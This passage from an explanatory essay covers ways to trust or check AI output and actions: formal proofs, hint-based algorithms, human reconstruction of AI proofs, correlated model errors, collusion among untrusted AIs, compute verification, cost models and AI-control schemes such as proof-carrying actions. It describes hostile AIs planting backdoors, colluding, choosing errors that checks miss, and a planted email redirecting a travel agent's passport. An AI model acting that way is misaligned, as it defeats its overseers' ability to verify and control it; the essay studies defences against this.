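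This translation again requires users to trust compilers, the "minor scandal" that Beeson describes. Beeson adds that trusting fairly simple, well-tested translation software is less risky than trusting a separate program for each piece of mathematics. Some systems reduce the risk further. For example, ACL2's language is a subset of the programming language Common Lisp, so its programs need almost no translation.

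The algorithm and its proof can both come from an AI, even a hostile one. A proof of correctness covers every input, so it rules out backdoors that random tests could miss, like the one in the model that screened tax returns. But the proof requires a specification, and nobody has an exact definition of a fraudulent return. The AI also keeps some influence when several answers are correct. If 1,024 delivery schedules meet the user's requirements, the AI that wrote the algorithm decides which one the user gets.

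### Using an untrusted prediction as a hint

A user who already has a reliable method can use an AI's answer to speed it up without having to trust the answer. Computer scientists study this as *algorithms with predictions*. The survey *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) compares it to looking for a novel by Agatha Christie in a bookshop. A customer who knows the alphabet starts near the beginning of the mystery shelves and looks further along if that guess is wrong.

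Suppose a user wants to find an entry in a sorted list of a million. Ordinary binary search looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. It needs at most 20 looks. Now suppose an AI predicts that the entry is at position 700,000, and it is really at 700,011. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (2018), describe a simple way to use the prediction. The user looks at the predicted position first, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 places further on, until an entry is too large. Binary search then covers the gap between the last two positions:

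| Position | 700,000 | 700,002 | 700,004 | 700,008 | 700,016 | 700,012 | 700,010 | 700,011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | too small | too small | too small | too small | too large | too large | too small | found |

The search takes eight looks instead of about 20. If the first entry had been too large, the user would have moved backwards in the same way.

*Tree Search With Distributional Predictions* (2026) names three properties that such a method should have. *Consistency* means that it does well when the prediction is good. This search needs only one look if the prediction is perfect. *Smoothness* means that performance declines gradually as the prediction gets worse. This search needs about two more looks each time the error doubles. *Robustness* means that the number of looks stays within a fixed limit however bad the prediction is. If the AI predicts position 1 and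 the entry is at 900,000, this search takes up to 39 looks, about twice as many as binary search.

A hostile AI can therefore waste the user's time but cannot change the result, because the user stops only on seeing either the entry or two neighbouring entries that it would have to fall between. The user can also limit the wasted time by giving up on the hint after five jumps and switching to binary search, which keeps the total to at most 26 looks.

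In other problems a bad hint does more than waste time, because the user has to act before knowing the truth. *Tree Search With Predictions* (2026) lists ski rental among the problems researchers have studied in this way. Suppose renting skis costs $10 a day, buying them costs $100, and the skier does not know how long the season will last. A skier without a prediction can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. This costs at most $190, when someone who knew the season's length would have paid $100.

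If an AI predicts a long season, a skier who believes it will buy immediately, and will pay ten times the ideal if the snow melts after a day. A more cautious skier buys on the fifth day. If the prediction is right, this costs $140, or 1.4 times the ideal. If the season ends that day, the skier has spent 2.8 times the $50 that renting would have cost. If the AI predicts a short season, the cautious skier waits until the twentieth day to buy, and pays at most 2.9 times the ideal. Using the prediction this way improves on the factor of 1.9 when the prediction is right, but can do worse than 1.9 when it is wrong. The skier can choose how much to risk by buying earlier or later.

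*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trade-offs across the field, for problems such as caching, graph algorithms and database index design. Robustness always depends on having an acceptable method to fall back on. A user who asks for a proof of an open conjecture has no such method, so a bad hint may leave them with nothing.

### How two researchers rebuilt an AI's proof

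Running an algorithm that has been proved correct shows that an answer is right but may not explain why. Beeson remarks that seeing all 20 million cases of Gonthier's computation would not explain why its result is right either. People who want to understand a result, or who do not want to rely on a machine alone, can work it out again themselves.

Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams did this in 2026 for two problems. *3SUM* asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. *All-pairs shortest paths* asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook methods take about *n*³ steps. Nobody had reduced these exponents in decades, so researchers had hypothesized that it was impossible and had used that hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

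An internal research model at Anthropic refuted both hypotheses. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed a faster algorithm, writing 16 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) without human input. Anthropic sent the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September, and their paper appeared in October.

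The algorithm calculates selected entries in the product of an *N* × *D* matrix and a *D* × *N* matrix, where *D* is much smaller than *N*. If the user needs *N*²/√*D* of the product's *N*² entries, calculating them one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* operations, and calculating the whole product takes slightly more than *N*². The new method starts from an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which repeatedly breaks the product into smaller products. The new method skips every smaller product that contributes nothing to the entries the user needs. Those entries share most of the remaining smaller products, so Alman and Vassilevska Williams's best version takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063 operations.

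Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this kind. They did so to argue that the matrix problem was hard, since a fast method for it would also solve the other two quickly. Now that a fast method exists, combining it with these translations solves 3SUM in about *n*^1.9992 time and shortest paths in about *n*^2.9995 time.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams changed a good deal of what they received:

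- They rewrote the main argument without the specialist language of tensors, so that non-experts could follow it.
- They left out the AI's own translation from one problem to another and used published ones.
- They added a version that prepares the two matrices in advance and then answers questions about any entry, which refuted several further conjectures.
- They left out more complicated versions with slightly better exponents.

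Replacing the AI's translation with published ones also reduces the AI's ability to influence readers by choosing among correct answers. Anything the AI might have hidden in that part of its proof did not reach them.

The two researchers were unusually well prepared. They were experts on both the matrix methods and the translations, and they had already tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. An AI proof that uses ideas far from anything people have tried could take much longer to reconstruct. The researchers also did not work entirely in a trusted setting, because they used Claude to help with writing and to check mathematical details. Afterwards, an Anthropic model certified the main results in Lean. Its list of certified theorems does not include the versions for real numbers, so those depend on the written argument.

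The algorithm is not useful to run, even for someone who understands it, because its hidden constants are enormous. Even without them, *n*^1.9992 does not fall to half of *n*² until *n* is about 10³⁷⁶.

A second case followed within weeks, when OpenAI proved that the *exponential-time hypothesis* is false. The hypothesis held that any method of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-variable clauses can be satisfied must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted their own proofs, which aimed for simplicity rather than the best possible running time, and recommends that readers start with O'Donnell's. A reconstruction can deliberately prove less than the original if that makes it easier to understand.

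People cannot reconstruct everything an AI produces. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October claimed to settle 372 major open problems, and in *Open No More*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) expected researchers to need a while to process them. If each manuscript took two experts a month, all 722 would take about 120 years of expert work, and there would have to be enough qualified experts to do it. Human reconstruction therefore suits a small number of important results, and someone has to choose which ones.

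### When several systems agree

A user who cannot redo the work might ask another system to do it. Repeating a computation with a separate program is an old precaution. After Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken first proved the four-colour theorem by computer, the referees commissioned an independent program to check the calculations. Beeson counts the agreement between the results as some evidence against a bug.

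As with proof checkers, agreement between systems is the strongest evidence when their errors are unrelated. Two systems can be wrong on the same questions even if neither has copied anything from the other, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each system is wrong on 1% of questions, and all the errors fall on the hardest tenth, where each is wrong 10% of the time. Both are then wrong on 10% × 10% × 10% of all questions, or one in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only one in 10,000.

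In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification to make a decision in a simplified missile-defence system. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs. Each program was right on more than 99% of the inputs, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent errors would have produced, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

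Language models have more in common than those students did, because companies train them on much of the same text and often by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong options, the figure would be about 33%. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The models are now old, but the finding suggests that agreement between models will not automatically become better evidence that an answer is right as models improve.

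Disagreement between systems is more informative than agreement. If two systems give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, and the user knows which answers to check. Asking several models is therefore mainly a way to find errors, and the user should expect to miss the errors the models share.

### Whether the systems would collude

Hostile systems might also agree on a false answer deliberately. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that users can prevent this by the way they arrange the systems, even if each one is more intelligent than any human and none is trustworthy. Some systems would propose answers, and others would compete to find faults in them. Drexler lists conditions that affect how easily they could collude:

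| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| few systems | many systems |
| a plan that works if only some take part | a plan that fails if one defects |
| similar histories and aims | different histories and opposed aims |
| free communication | few, limited channels |
| repeated decisions that others can observe | single decisions with little to observe |
| shared knowledge of the situation | little shared knowledge |

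Drexler points out that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions on the right. A variety of systems produces a wider range of proposals, and a variety of critics finds more faults. Giving a system only the information its task requires is also normal practice. Any one critic might expose a deception, so the conspirators would need all of them to stay silent.

The list is a sensible guide to making collusion harder, but Drexler's argument does not fully support his conclusion that such conditions would "effectively preclude" it. Systems that can work out what the others will do may not need to communicate to collude. Yudkowsky raised this objection to Christiano's genies, and Christiano eventually conceded that the scheme did not work. It is also hard to guarantee that the systems differ. Models from different companies make correlated errors, which suggests that changing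 supplier may not make much difference.

Even when a critic is honest, the user still has to decide whether a fault it reports is real, because a hostile critic could raise false alarms about good answers. The obfuscated arguments problem in debate shows that an honest critic may also detect that a conclusion is wrong without being able to point to the faulty step. Drexler's arrangement is therefore most convincing where the user can easily check a reported fault, such as an input that crashes a program, because a single defector can then end the collusion.

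### Rerunning an AI's declared computation

Sometimes the user wants to know whether a company or a government ran the AI that it says it ran. A short proof of execution could settle this, but such proofs are still expensive for large models. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes to rerun a random sample of the work on trusted machines. The design is for rival countries that have agreed to limit what they do with AI. One country operates a data centre, and the other inspects it without seeing its secrets:

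1. Simple devices on the data centre's cables calculate hashes of all the traffic to and from the AI machines. The inspector receives only the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the traffic itself and declares what each part of it was, for example a reply to a certain request.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers inside the data centre.
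4. These computers confirm that the traffic matches the hashes. They then run the declared model on the declared input and compare the result with the recorded output.
5. Only a brief verdict leaves the building.

Neither country would trust a computer that the other had built. Cankaya therefore recommends at least three sets of computers, with the operator, the inspector and a third party each supplying one. A verdict is released only if all three agree. This again depends on the computers' failures being uncorrelated, so they need different suppliers and should share as little code as possible.

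Rerunning a large model also requires powerful chips, which are too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya proposes using a small, simple computer to control the powerful one. The small computer passes on the input but withholds the output that the operator declared, so a compromised chip can't just copy that output and has to carry out the computation to get a match.

A mismatch can occur without cheating. The operator may have declared the wrong model or settings by mistake, the equipment may have failed, or the numbers may have been added in a different order, which can change the result because of rounding. To three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back down, but adding 0.004 to 0.004 first and then adding 1.00 gives 1.01. AI chips add millions of numbers in an order that can vary between runs. Cankaya cites a system called Verde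 that fixes the order and obtains identical results on several kinds of Nvidia chip. However, Cankaya treats a challenge as failed outright if the operator does not produce traffic that matches a hash.

The proposal relies on deterrence. A government that secretly breaks an agreement wants to stay hidden, so the inspector needs to catch only one violation, and random sampling makes repeated violations risky. A single violation may still go undetected. Cankaya presents the design as a draft for others to criticise, and several parts still need engineering work or tests against attack.

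Like a proof of execution, a match shows only that the declared model produces the recorded output from the declared input, not that the output is true or harmless. It rules out a secret substitute for that piece of work and later changes to the reply, but it does not reveal work that the operator never declared. To limit undeclared work, Cankaya would require the operator to account for all traffic leaving the machines, and might have the inspector fill the machines' spare memory with random data.

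## What each option costs and how to choose

Believing an answer costs nothing at first, and recomputing it may cost more than the answer is worth. A user can compare the options by estimating the *expected cost* of each, which is the average cost per answer over many similar answers, including the harm from wrong answers that nobody catches.

### An expected-cost model

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, and *L* the loss if the user relies on a wrong one.

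- Believing costs *pL*.
- Checking costs the price of the check, plus the loss from errors it misses, plus a fallback for every answer it rejects.
- Recomputing costs the price of the work, plus the loss from mistakes in the recomputation.

The fallback is whatever the user does without an accepted answer, such as paying an expert to do the work.

Suppose an engineering firm gets calculations from an AI. One in 100 is wrong, and relying on a wrong one costs $100,000. A check costs $50, misses 2% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. An engineer can redo a calculation for $2,000, which is also the fallback. If the engineer never makes mistakes, the expected costs are:

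- Believing: 1% × $100,000 = $1,000
- Checking: $50 + $20 + $119 = $189
- Recomputing: $2,000

The $20 is the loss from missed errors, 1% × 2% × $100,000. The $119 pays for the fallback, which redoes the 5.93% of answers that the check rejects. Most of the rejected answers were right, so $99 of the $189 is spent redoing correct answers. Halving the false rejections would save the firm about as much as getting the check for free.

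The best option depends on the size of the loss:

| Loss from a wrong answer | Believe | Check | Recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100 | $171 | $2,000 |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $189 | $2,000 |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $2,169 | $2,000 |

Believing is cheapest for losses below about $17,000, recomputing for losses above about $9.2 million, and checking for losses in between. But engineers make mistakes, and if an engineer gets more than about one calculation in 4,700 wrong, recomputing is never cheaper than checking, however large the loss.

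If the specification is right, a sound checker would miss no errors, so it would cost $169 per answer however large the loss from an error. But building the checker and writing the specification also cost money. If the ordinary $189 check cost $50,000 to develop, the firm would have to check 62 answers before it saved money compared with believing them.

These figures assume that the AI's errors are accidental. Suppose it is still wrong 1% of the time, but chooses errors that the check always misses. Checking then costs $1,149: $50 for the check itself, $1,000 in losses and $99 for redoing right answers. This is worse than believing the AI, because the firm pays for the check and the redone work without avoiding any losses.

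A user rarely knows which kind of source they have, but they can work out how likely a deliberate error would have to be to change their decision. In this example, recomputing becomes cheaper than checking once there is more than about a 1.8% chance that an answer is a deliberate error the check will miss.

### How many answers to test

Instead of checking every answer, a user can test a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the answers are faulty, the probability that *k* random tests find at least one fault is

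1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 1% of the answers are faulty, 300 tests have a 95% chance of finding a fault. At $50 each, they cost $15,000. If one answer in a million is faulty, 300 tests have only a 0.03% chance of finding a fault. To reach 95%, the user would need about three million tests, which would cost $150 million. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/*f* tests, where *f* is the fraction of answers that are faulty.

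*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses this rule to check whether a company ran the AI model it advertised. The company commits to a record of the computation, then proves that randomly selected parts are correct. The default setting is designed to catch responses in which at least half of the computation, weighted by how much computing each part takes, or at least half of the generated words and word fragments break the rules. With 315 samples, the chance that any such response passes is below one in a trillion, even if the company makes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts to get a favourable sample. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof.

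The system lets anything below the threshold pass. Song accepts this because a company that cheats to save money, for example by substituting a cheaper model, usually has to cheat throughout the response. The system isn't meant to catch a company that changes one important word.

Rare errors with enormous losses are the hardest case. An error with a one-in-a-million chance and a loss of $1 billion has an expected cost of $1,000 per answer, the same as in the engineering example. But after 300 tests without an error, the user still could not tell whether the chance is one in a million or one in 10,000, and at one in 10,000 the expected cost would be $100,000. Expected cost is also a poor guide for a user whom a single loss would ruin. Such a user should apply a sound check to every answer, recompute every answer, or limit how much depends on any one of them. If none of these is possible, good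 results from random tests do not justify going ahead.

### When to pay for the stronger check

Many users have both a cheap, unreliable check and an expensive, reliable one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026, ICML) studies how to combine them. The cheap check, called *weak verification*, gives each answer a score *w* from 0 to 1. The score might be another AI model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. *Strong verification* might be an expert's review or a real-world test.

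The rule has two thresholds. The user accepts answers that score above the upper one, rejects those that score below the lower one, and uses strong verification on the rest.

Kiyani and colleagues proved that a rule of this form is optimal if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. For each answer, the user picks whichever of three options has the lowest expected cost. Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs $100,000, rejecting a right one costs $10,000, and strong verification costs $2,000. Accepting an answer with score *w* has an expected cost of (1 − *w*) × $100,000, which is below $2,000 when *w* is above 0.98. Rejecting it has an expected cost of *w* × $10,000, which is below $2,000 when *w* is below 0.2. The user should therefore pay for strong verification when the score is between 0.2 and 0.98.

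To be useful, scores need to be *sharp* (often close to 0 or 1) as well as calibrated. If 70% of answers are right, a program that gives every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

In practice, users don't know whether the scores are calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed a method that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. The user sets a limit α on the share of wrong answers that the method accepts, and a limit β on the share of right answers that it rejects. After each strong verification, the method can raise or lower a threshold. It also sends a few randomly chosen high-scoring and low-scoring answers for strong verification, because its mistakes on those answers would otherwise go undetected.

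The method guarantees that, with high probability, both error rates stay within their limits plus a margin that shrinks as it handles more answers. This holds for any sequence of questions, any AI and any scores, however bad. But the margin can be large. Suppose the limit α is 5%, the method sends at least 10% of the confident cases for strong verification, and it adjusts the thresholds in steps of 0.05. After 10,000 wrong answers, the guarantee is only that, with 95% confidence, the method has accepted no more than about 15% of them. The measured error rates were much lower, between 4.3% and 5.4% for limits of 5%.

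The guarantee also assumes that strong verification is always right, and it covers only the average over all answers. A hostile source could concentrate its accepted errors on the questions that matter most. If it tells only one lie, the margin exceeds 100%, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, scored each move, and a program that knew the solution provided strong verification.

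| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong verifications per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong verification of every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two thresholds, error limits of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Two thresholds, error limits of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Scores only | 33.6% | 0 |

With limits of 1%, the method used 46% fewer strong verifications and solved almost as many puzzles. On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, it got 60% right with 2 strong verifications per problem, while verifying everything got 63.5% right with 2.8. The reduction was smaller there because the scores were less sharp. These models are now old, and strong verification was easy in both experiments because the correct answers were already known. The results show how many strong verifications the method can avoid, but not how much money it would save where each one takes an expert's time.

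### What it costs to prove which model ran

The prices in the engineering example are invented. Real prices vary enormously, and some have changed a lot within a year. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still said that proving cryptographically that a language model had produced an output was thousands of times slower than running the model. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) reported that none of the four vendors it covered offered such proofs, and judged the overhead far too high for commercial use with the largest models.

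Figures from November are lower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured zkLLM, an earlier system, on one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters. Song gives a figure for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) tested a new system on three models with 30 to 32 billion parameters.

| System | Time to make the proof, compared with running the model |
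|---|---|
| zkLLM | 249 to 341 times |
| FlashProve | 71 to 93 times |
| Sable | 41 to 50 times |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because each figure is measured against a different way of running the model. For Sable, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public prices for computing time. The recipient can check it in 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core, without having the model.

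Sable's proofs also take up 106 to 477 mebibytes, and they are unsuitable for secret models because they gradually reveal the model's parameters. The company must also run a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. For one of the three models, this version's top-ranked next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. The whole-number versions of the other two scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

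A user who has the model and suitable hardware can run it again for about a seventh of a cent, so a proof is worth paying for mainly when the user cannot do that. Xia and colleagues list cheaper alternatives, but each requires a further assumption. Special hardware can certify which program it ran, but the user has to trust the manufacturer. Several providers can repeat the work, but at least one of them has to be honest.

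Xia and colleagues also warn that a provider can choose a large model's parameters so that it effectively computes no more than a much smaller one. The proof will still be valid, so the user may pay for a proof without getting the capable model they expected.

### What it costs to write formal proofs

Formal proofs used to take a lot of work because people had to write them. Around 2005, Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook took a working week, about ten times as long as writing a good informal proof. The formal text was about four times as long as the source file of the ordinary version. At that rate, a 500-page book would take one person about ten years.

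AI has greatly cut this time. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) had about 30,000 AI agents translate a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages into Lean. The agents wrote about 130,000 lines and finished in a week. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate the cost at $100,000, or about $200 a page.

The price per page has changed much less than the time. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) quotes Hales's 2008 estimate of $150 a page for outsourced human labour. But Gloeckle and colleagues spent about half of their input tokens on agents they later abandoned, and they expected to cut the cost by a factor of 3 to 10 without a better model. They also used Claude 4.5 Opus, which newer models have since overtaken, so the same work is probably cheaper now.

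The $200 does not include a careful human reading of the formal statements and definitions. Gloeckle and colleagues spot-checked only the important ones. They report that agents wrote two different definitions, both wrong, of the *Bender–Knuth involution*, a way of rearranging tables of numbers that the book takes five pages to define. Other agents then proved the results that happened to hold for the wrong definitions. Where a result was false under them, the agents left counterexamples but did not trace the cause.

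Correcting such mistakes can take a lot of skilled work. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), AI agents formalised a logic textbook, and experts then spent about six person-months on the result, raising more than 600 issues and rewriting roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. *EconCSLib* (2026) estimates that the AI's work on a set of economics papers would have cost about $16,400 at list prices, although a $200-a-month subscription covered it. Nobody had yet done what the project calls the expensive part, which is checking that the formal statements matched the papers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed little of this checking, because specialists had already examined the statement.

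Authors who formalise their own results already know what the statements should mean. Bernstein did this for four papers without AI and spent a few weeks on each, while the rest of the research took about a year in total. Two other papers would have taken a few months each to formalise, because the libraries lacked the necessary background.

### The shortage of expert reviewers

Even before AI wrote proofs, there were too few people to check them. Gloeckle and colleagues say that journal referees often cannot verify every proof in detail. They quote the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who said that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem received much more attention, but few results can get twelve specialist referees, the number that Barendregt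 and Wiedijk report it took.

Bernstein argues that referees who receive a computer-checked formal proof can spend much less time worrying about errors and concentrate on whether the result is new and interesting. They still have to read the formal statement.

A shortage of experts can matter more than their price. Suppose the engineering firm has ten engineers, and redoing a calculation takes one of them two days. In a month of 21 working days, they can redo 105 calculations. Since the check rejects 5.93% of answers, the firm can handle only about 1,800 AI answers a month before the engineers fall behind. If the check wrongly rejected 1% of right answers instead of 5%, the firm could handle about 5,300. When the queue grows, the firm will be tempted to believe rejected answers without looking at them.

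Experts can achieve more by reviewing a specification that applies to many answers than by redoing individual calculations. If an engineer spends two working weeks reviewing a specification and the firm then uses it to check 1,000 answers, the review takes less than five minutes per answer. In the same two weeks, the engineer could redo only five calculations.

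## The three options when the AI acts: AI control and proof-carrying actions

An AI that only answers questions leaves the user to decide what to do next. Many AI systems now work as *agents*, which send messages, make payments and change software themselves. *AI control* refers to arrangements meant to keep a system safe to use even if it is not well-meaning. These arrangements must also keep the system useful, since switching it off would be safe too. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a related aim as containing a powerful AI securely while still getting useful information out of it.

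The three options for answers have rough equivalents for actions:

| Option | With an answer | With an action |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | use it without testing it | let the AI act, because someone has argued separately that this is safe |
| Check | test it, usually with a certificate | hold the action until a program, a person or a weaker trusted model approves it |
| Recompute | redo the work in the trusted setting | have a trusted model do the task, with the stronger AI's work as a hint at most |

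A *trusted model* is one that the user already assumes is not trying to deceive them, often because it is less capable.

### One software patch, handled three ways

Suppose a company's server receives messages from customers. Each message starts with a number giving its length, and the server copies that many bytes into a space with room for 512. If the number is 600, the server overwrites 88 bytes of neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit to take over the machine. A capable AI that the company does not trust finds this flaw and writes a patch.

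The company can *believe* the AI and let it install the patch itself, but it then needs an argument, made beforehand, that this is safe enough. Good behaviour in tests is as weak a basis for that argument as it is for believing answers. Limits that the AI cannot change are a better basis. For example, if the server holds no customer data, the AI can reach no other machine, and engineers can restore yesterday's version in five minutes, even a malicious patch would do only as much damage as the company can tolerate.

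To *check* the patch, the company holds it back while a program runs some tests and an engineer or a trusted model reads the changed lines. Suppose the patch only adds a rule that rejects any message with a length above 512 bytes. The server handles test messages of 100, 512 and 600 bytes correctly, and the reviewer approves. But the server stores the length as a number that can be negative. A length of −1 passes the rule, and the copying routine, which treats every length as non-negative, reads the same bits as an enormous length, so the server is still open to attack.

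To *recompute* the patch, the company has a trusted model write it. The stronger AI supplies only a message that triggers the flaw, and engineers confirm the flaw by sending that message to an isolated copy of the server. No code from the stronger AI enters the server. But the trusted model may be unable to repair the flaw, or may overlook negative lengths by honest mistake. It would probably do better if it could also read the stronger AI's patch, but it might then copy a fault along with the idea.

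### Approval is not a certificate

The comparison between answers and actions is loosest for checking. A reviewer's approval is a judgement that is sometimes wrong, so it carries no soundness guarantee. A certificate for the patch would be a formal proof that no message can make the server write outside the space. No such proof exists for the faulty patch, because a length of −1 is a counterexample. A sound checker would therefore reject anything the AI offered as a proof, but a clever explanation might convince a reviewer.

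The difference grows with repetition. Suppose a reviewer has an independent 95% chance of catching each harmful patch, and the company treats each rejection as an ordinary mistake and asks for another patch. After 14 harmful patches, the chance that at least one got through is about 51%. A sound checker would reject all 14. But a reviewer might object to harm that a proof about memory does not cover, such as a patch that secretly copies passwords into a log file.

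Timing matters more for actions than for answers. A user can set aside a doubtful answer for a month, but nobody can take back a sent email or the data that an attacker copied before engineers removed a bad patch. Monitoring may not prevent such harm, because it can miss a harmful action or detect it too late. Holding an action for review also has risks, because a server stays open to attack while its patch waits, and circumstances can change between the approval and the action.

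Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that having a person approve every action would also defeat much of the purpose of delegating work. A program could approve actions much faster if each came with a certificate.

### Code that carries a proof

Necula and Lee (1996) addressed a similar problem in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. Some applications run faster if they can install small programs inside an operating system's *kernel*, the part that controls the whole machine, but a malicious program there could damage anything. Necula and Lee proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which the kernel's designer publishes a safety policy and whoever supplies a program attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof before it runs the program.

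In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with a tag and a data word for each application. An application's program may read both, but may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. Consider a program with three steps:

1. Read the tag.
2. If the tag is 0, stop.
3. Add 1 to the data word.

The kernel works out from the program's instructions what must be true for the program to be safe. The program must be allowed to read the tag and, if the tag is not 0, to read and change the data word. The policy allows exactly this, so the proof is short. If a malicious supplier deletes step 2, the program would be safe only if it were allowed to change the data word whatever the tag is. That does not follow from the policy, so no valid proof exists. The supplier cannot reuse the old proof, because the kernel derives the condition from the program it received. Tampering can go unnoticed only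 if the altered program still obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tested the method on *packet filters*, which pick out the network traffic that an application wants. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the kernel could then run the filter any number of times without further safety checks. Necula reported in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in BPF, a restricted language that kernels interpreted for safety. Necula and Lee generated the proofs automatically for these filters, which had no loops, but they saw automating proof generation in general as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use.

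AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) reports results for tasks in which people wrote only the specification and an AI wrote both the program and its proof. The AI succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark proposes that people use their most powerful AI systems to write verified programs, and then run the programs instead of the AI.

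This is a form of recomputing, and it works only for tasks with a written specification that a program can meet. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports AI-written verified software but argues that it would not be competitive as a replacement for generally capable AI.

### A proof for every action

Ciliberto and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent's individual actions. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa, under a contract with three constraints:

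- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- The family's passport may go only to the consulate.
- Every hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

A program called the Airlock holds the passport, and the agent can reach the outside world only through the Airlock's tools. Before using a tool, the agent must prove that the action will satisfy all three constraints, whatever happens during the action and whatever the agent cannot see. If it has already committed €900, it can prove that a booking of up to €1,100 is within the budget, but not one of €1,150. The agent can divide the money among hotels as it likes, so nobody has to set a limit for each payment.

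In the paper's illustration, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The booking fails because the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists. The agent then asks for a rating and gets 5, and when it asks again it gets the same recorded 5. Later, it receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and that action fails too. Neither failure depends on the Airlock detecting the conflict of interest or the trick.

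Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold throughout the contract for any agent, including a malicious one. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, the Airlock runs as designed, the start-up and routine steps keep to the constraints, and the models cover everything the tools may do.

However, the theorem covers only the Airlock's records. If a hotel charges a fee that the model leaves out, the recorded total may stay below €2,000 while the family pays more. The ratings come from another AI model, which both sides choose when they sign the contract, so a proof that a hotel's rating is at least 7 does not show that the hotel is good.

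*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a similar system in which the agent states its intended action in a fixed format, and a solver checks whether the action can be consistent with a set of safety rules. This works well if the solver has every relevant fact. If some facts are missing, consistency is weaker than proof. For example, deleting a file may be consistent with the rule "never delete the only copy" if a second copy might exist. The Airlock is stricter and would require the agent to prove that a second copy exists.

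### Proof-carrying output

Some actions follow from a decision that a regulator may want to examine later. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose *proof-carrying output* for such cases. An authority publishes a rule that a program can evaluate, and the AI returns its output with a proof that the output obeys the rule. For example, an AI might calculate someone's tax from signed documents and prove that the result follows from them under the published tax rules. The person or company responsible then takes these steps:

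1. Check the proof with an independent program.
2. Record a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the output, the proof, the version of the checking program and the time, in a ledger that nobody can alter afterwards.
3. Act on the output.
4. Reveal the proof if an auditor asks for it.

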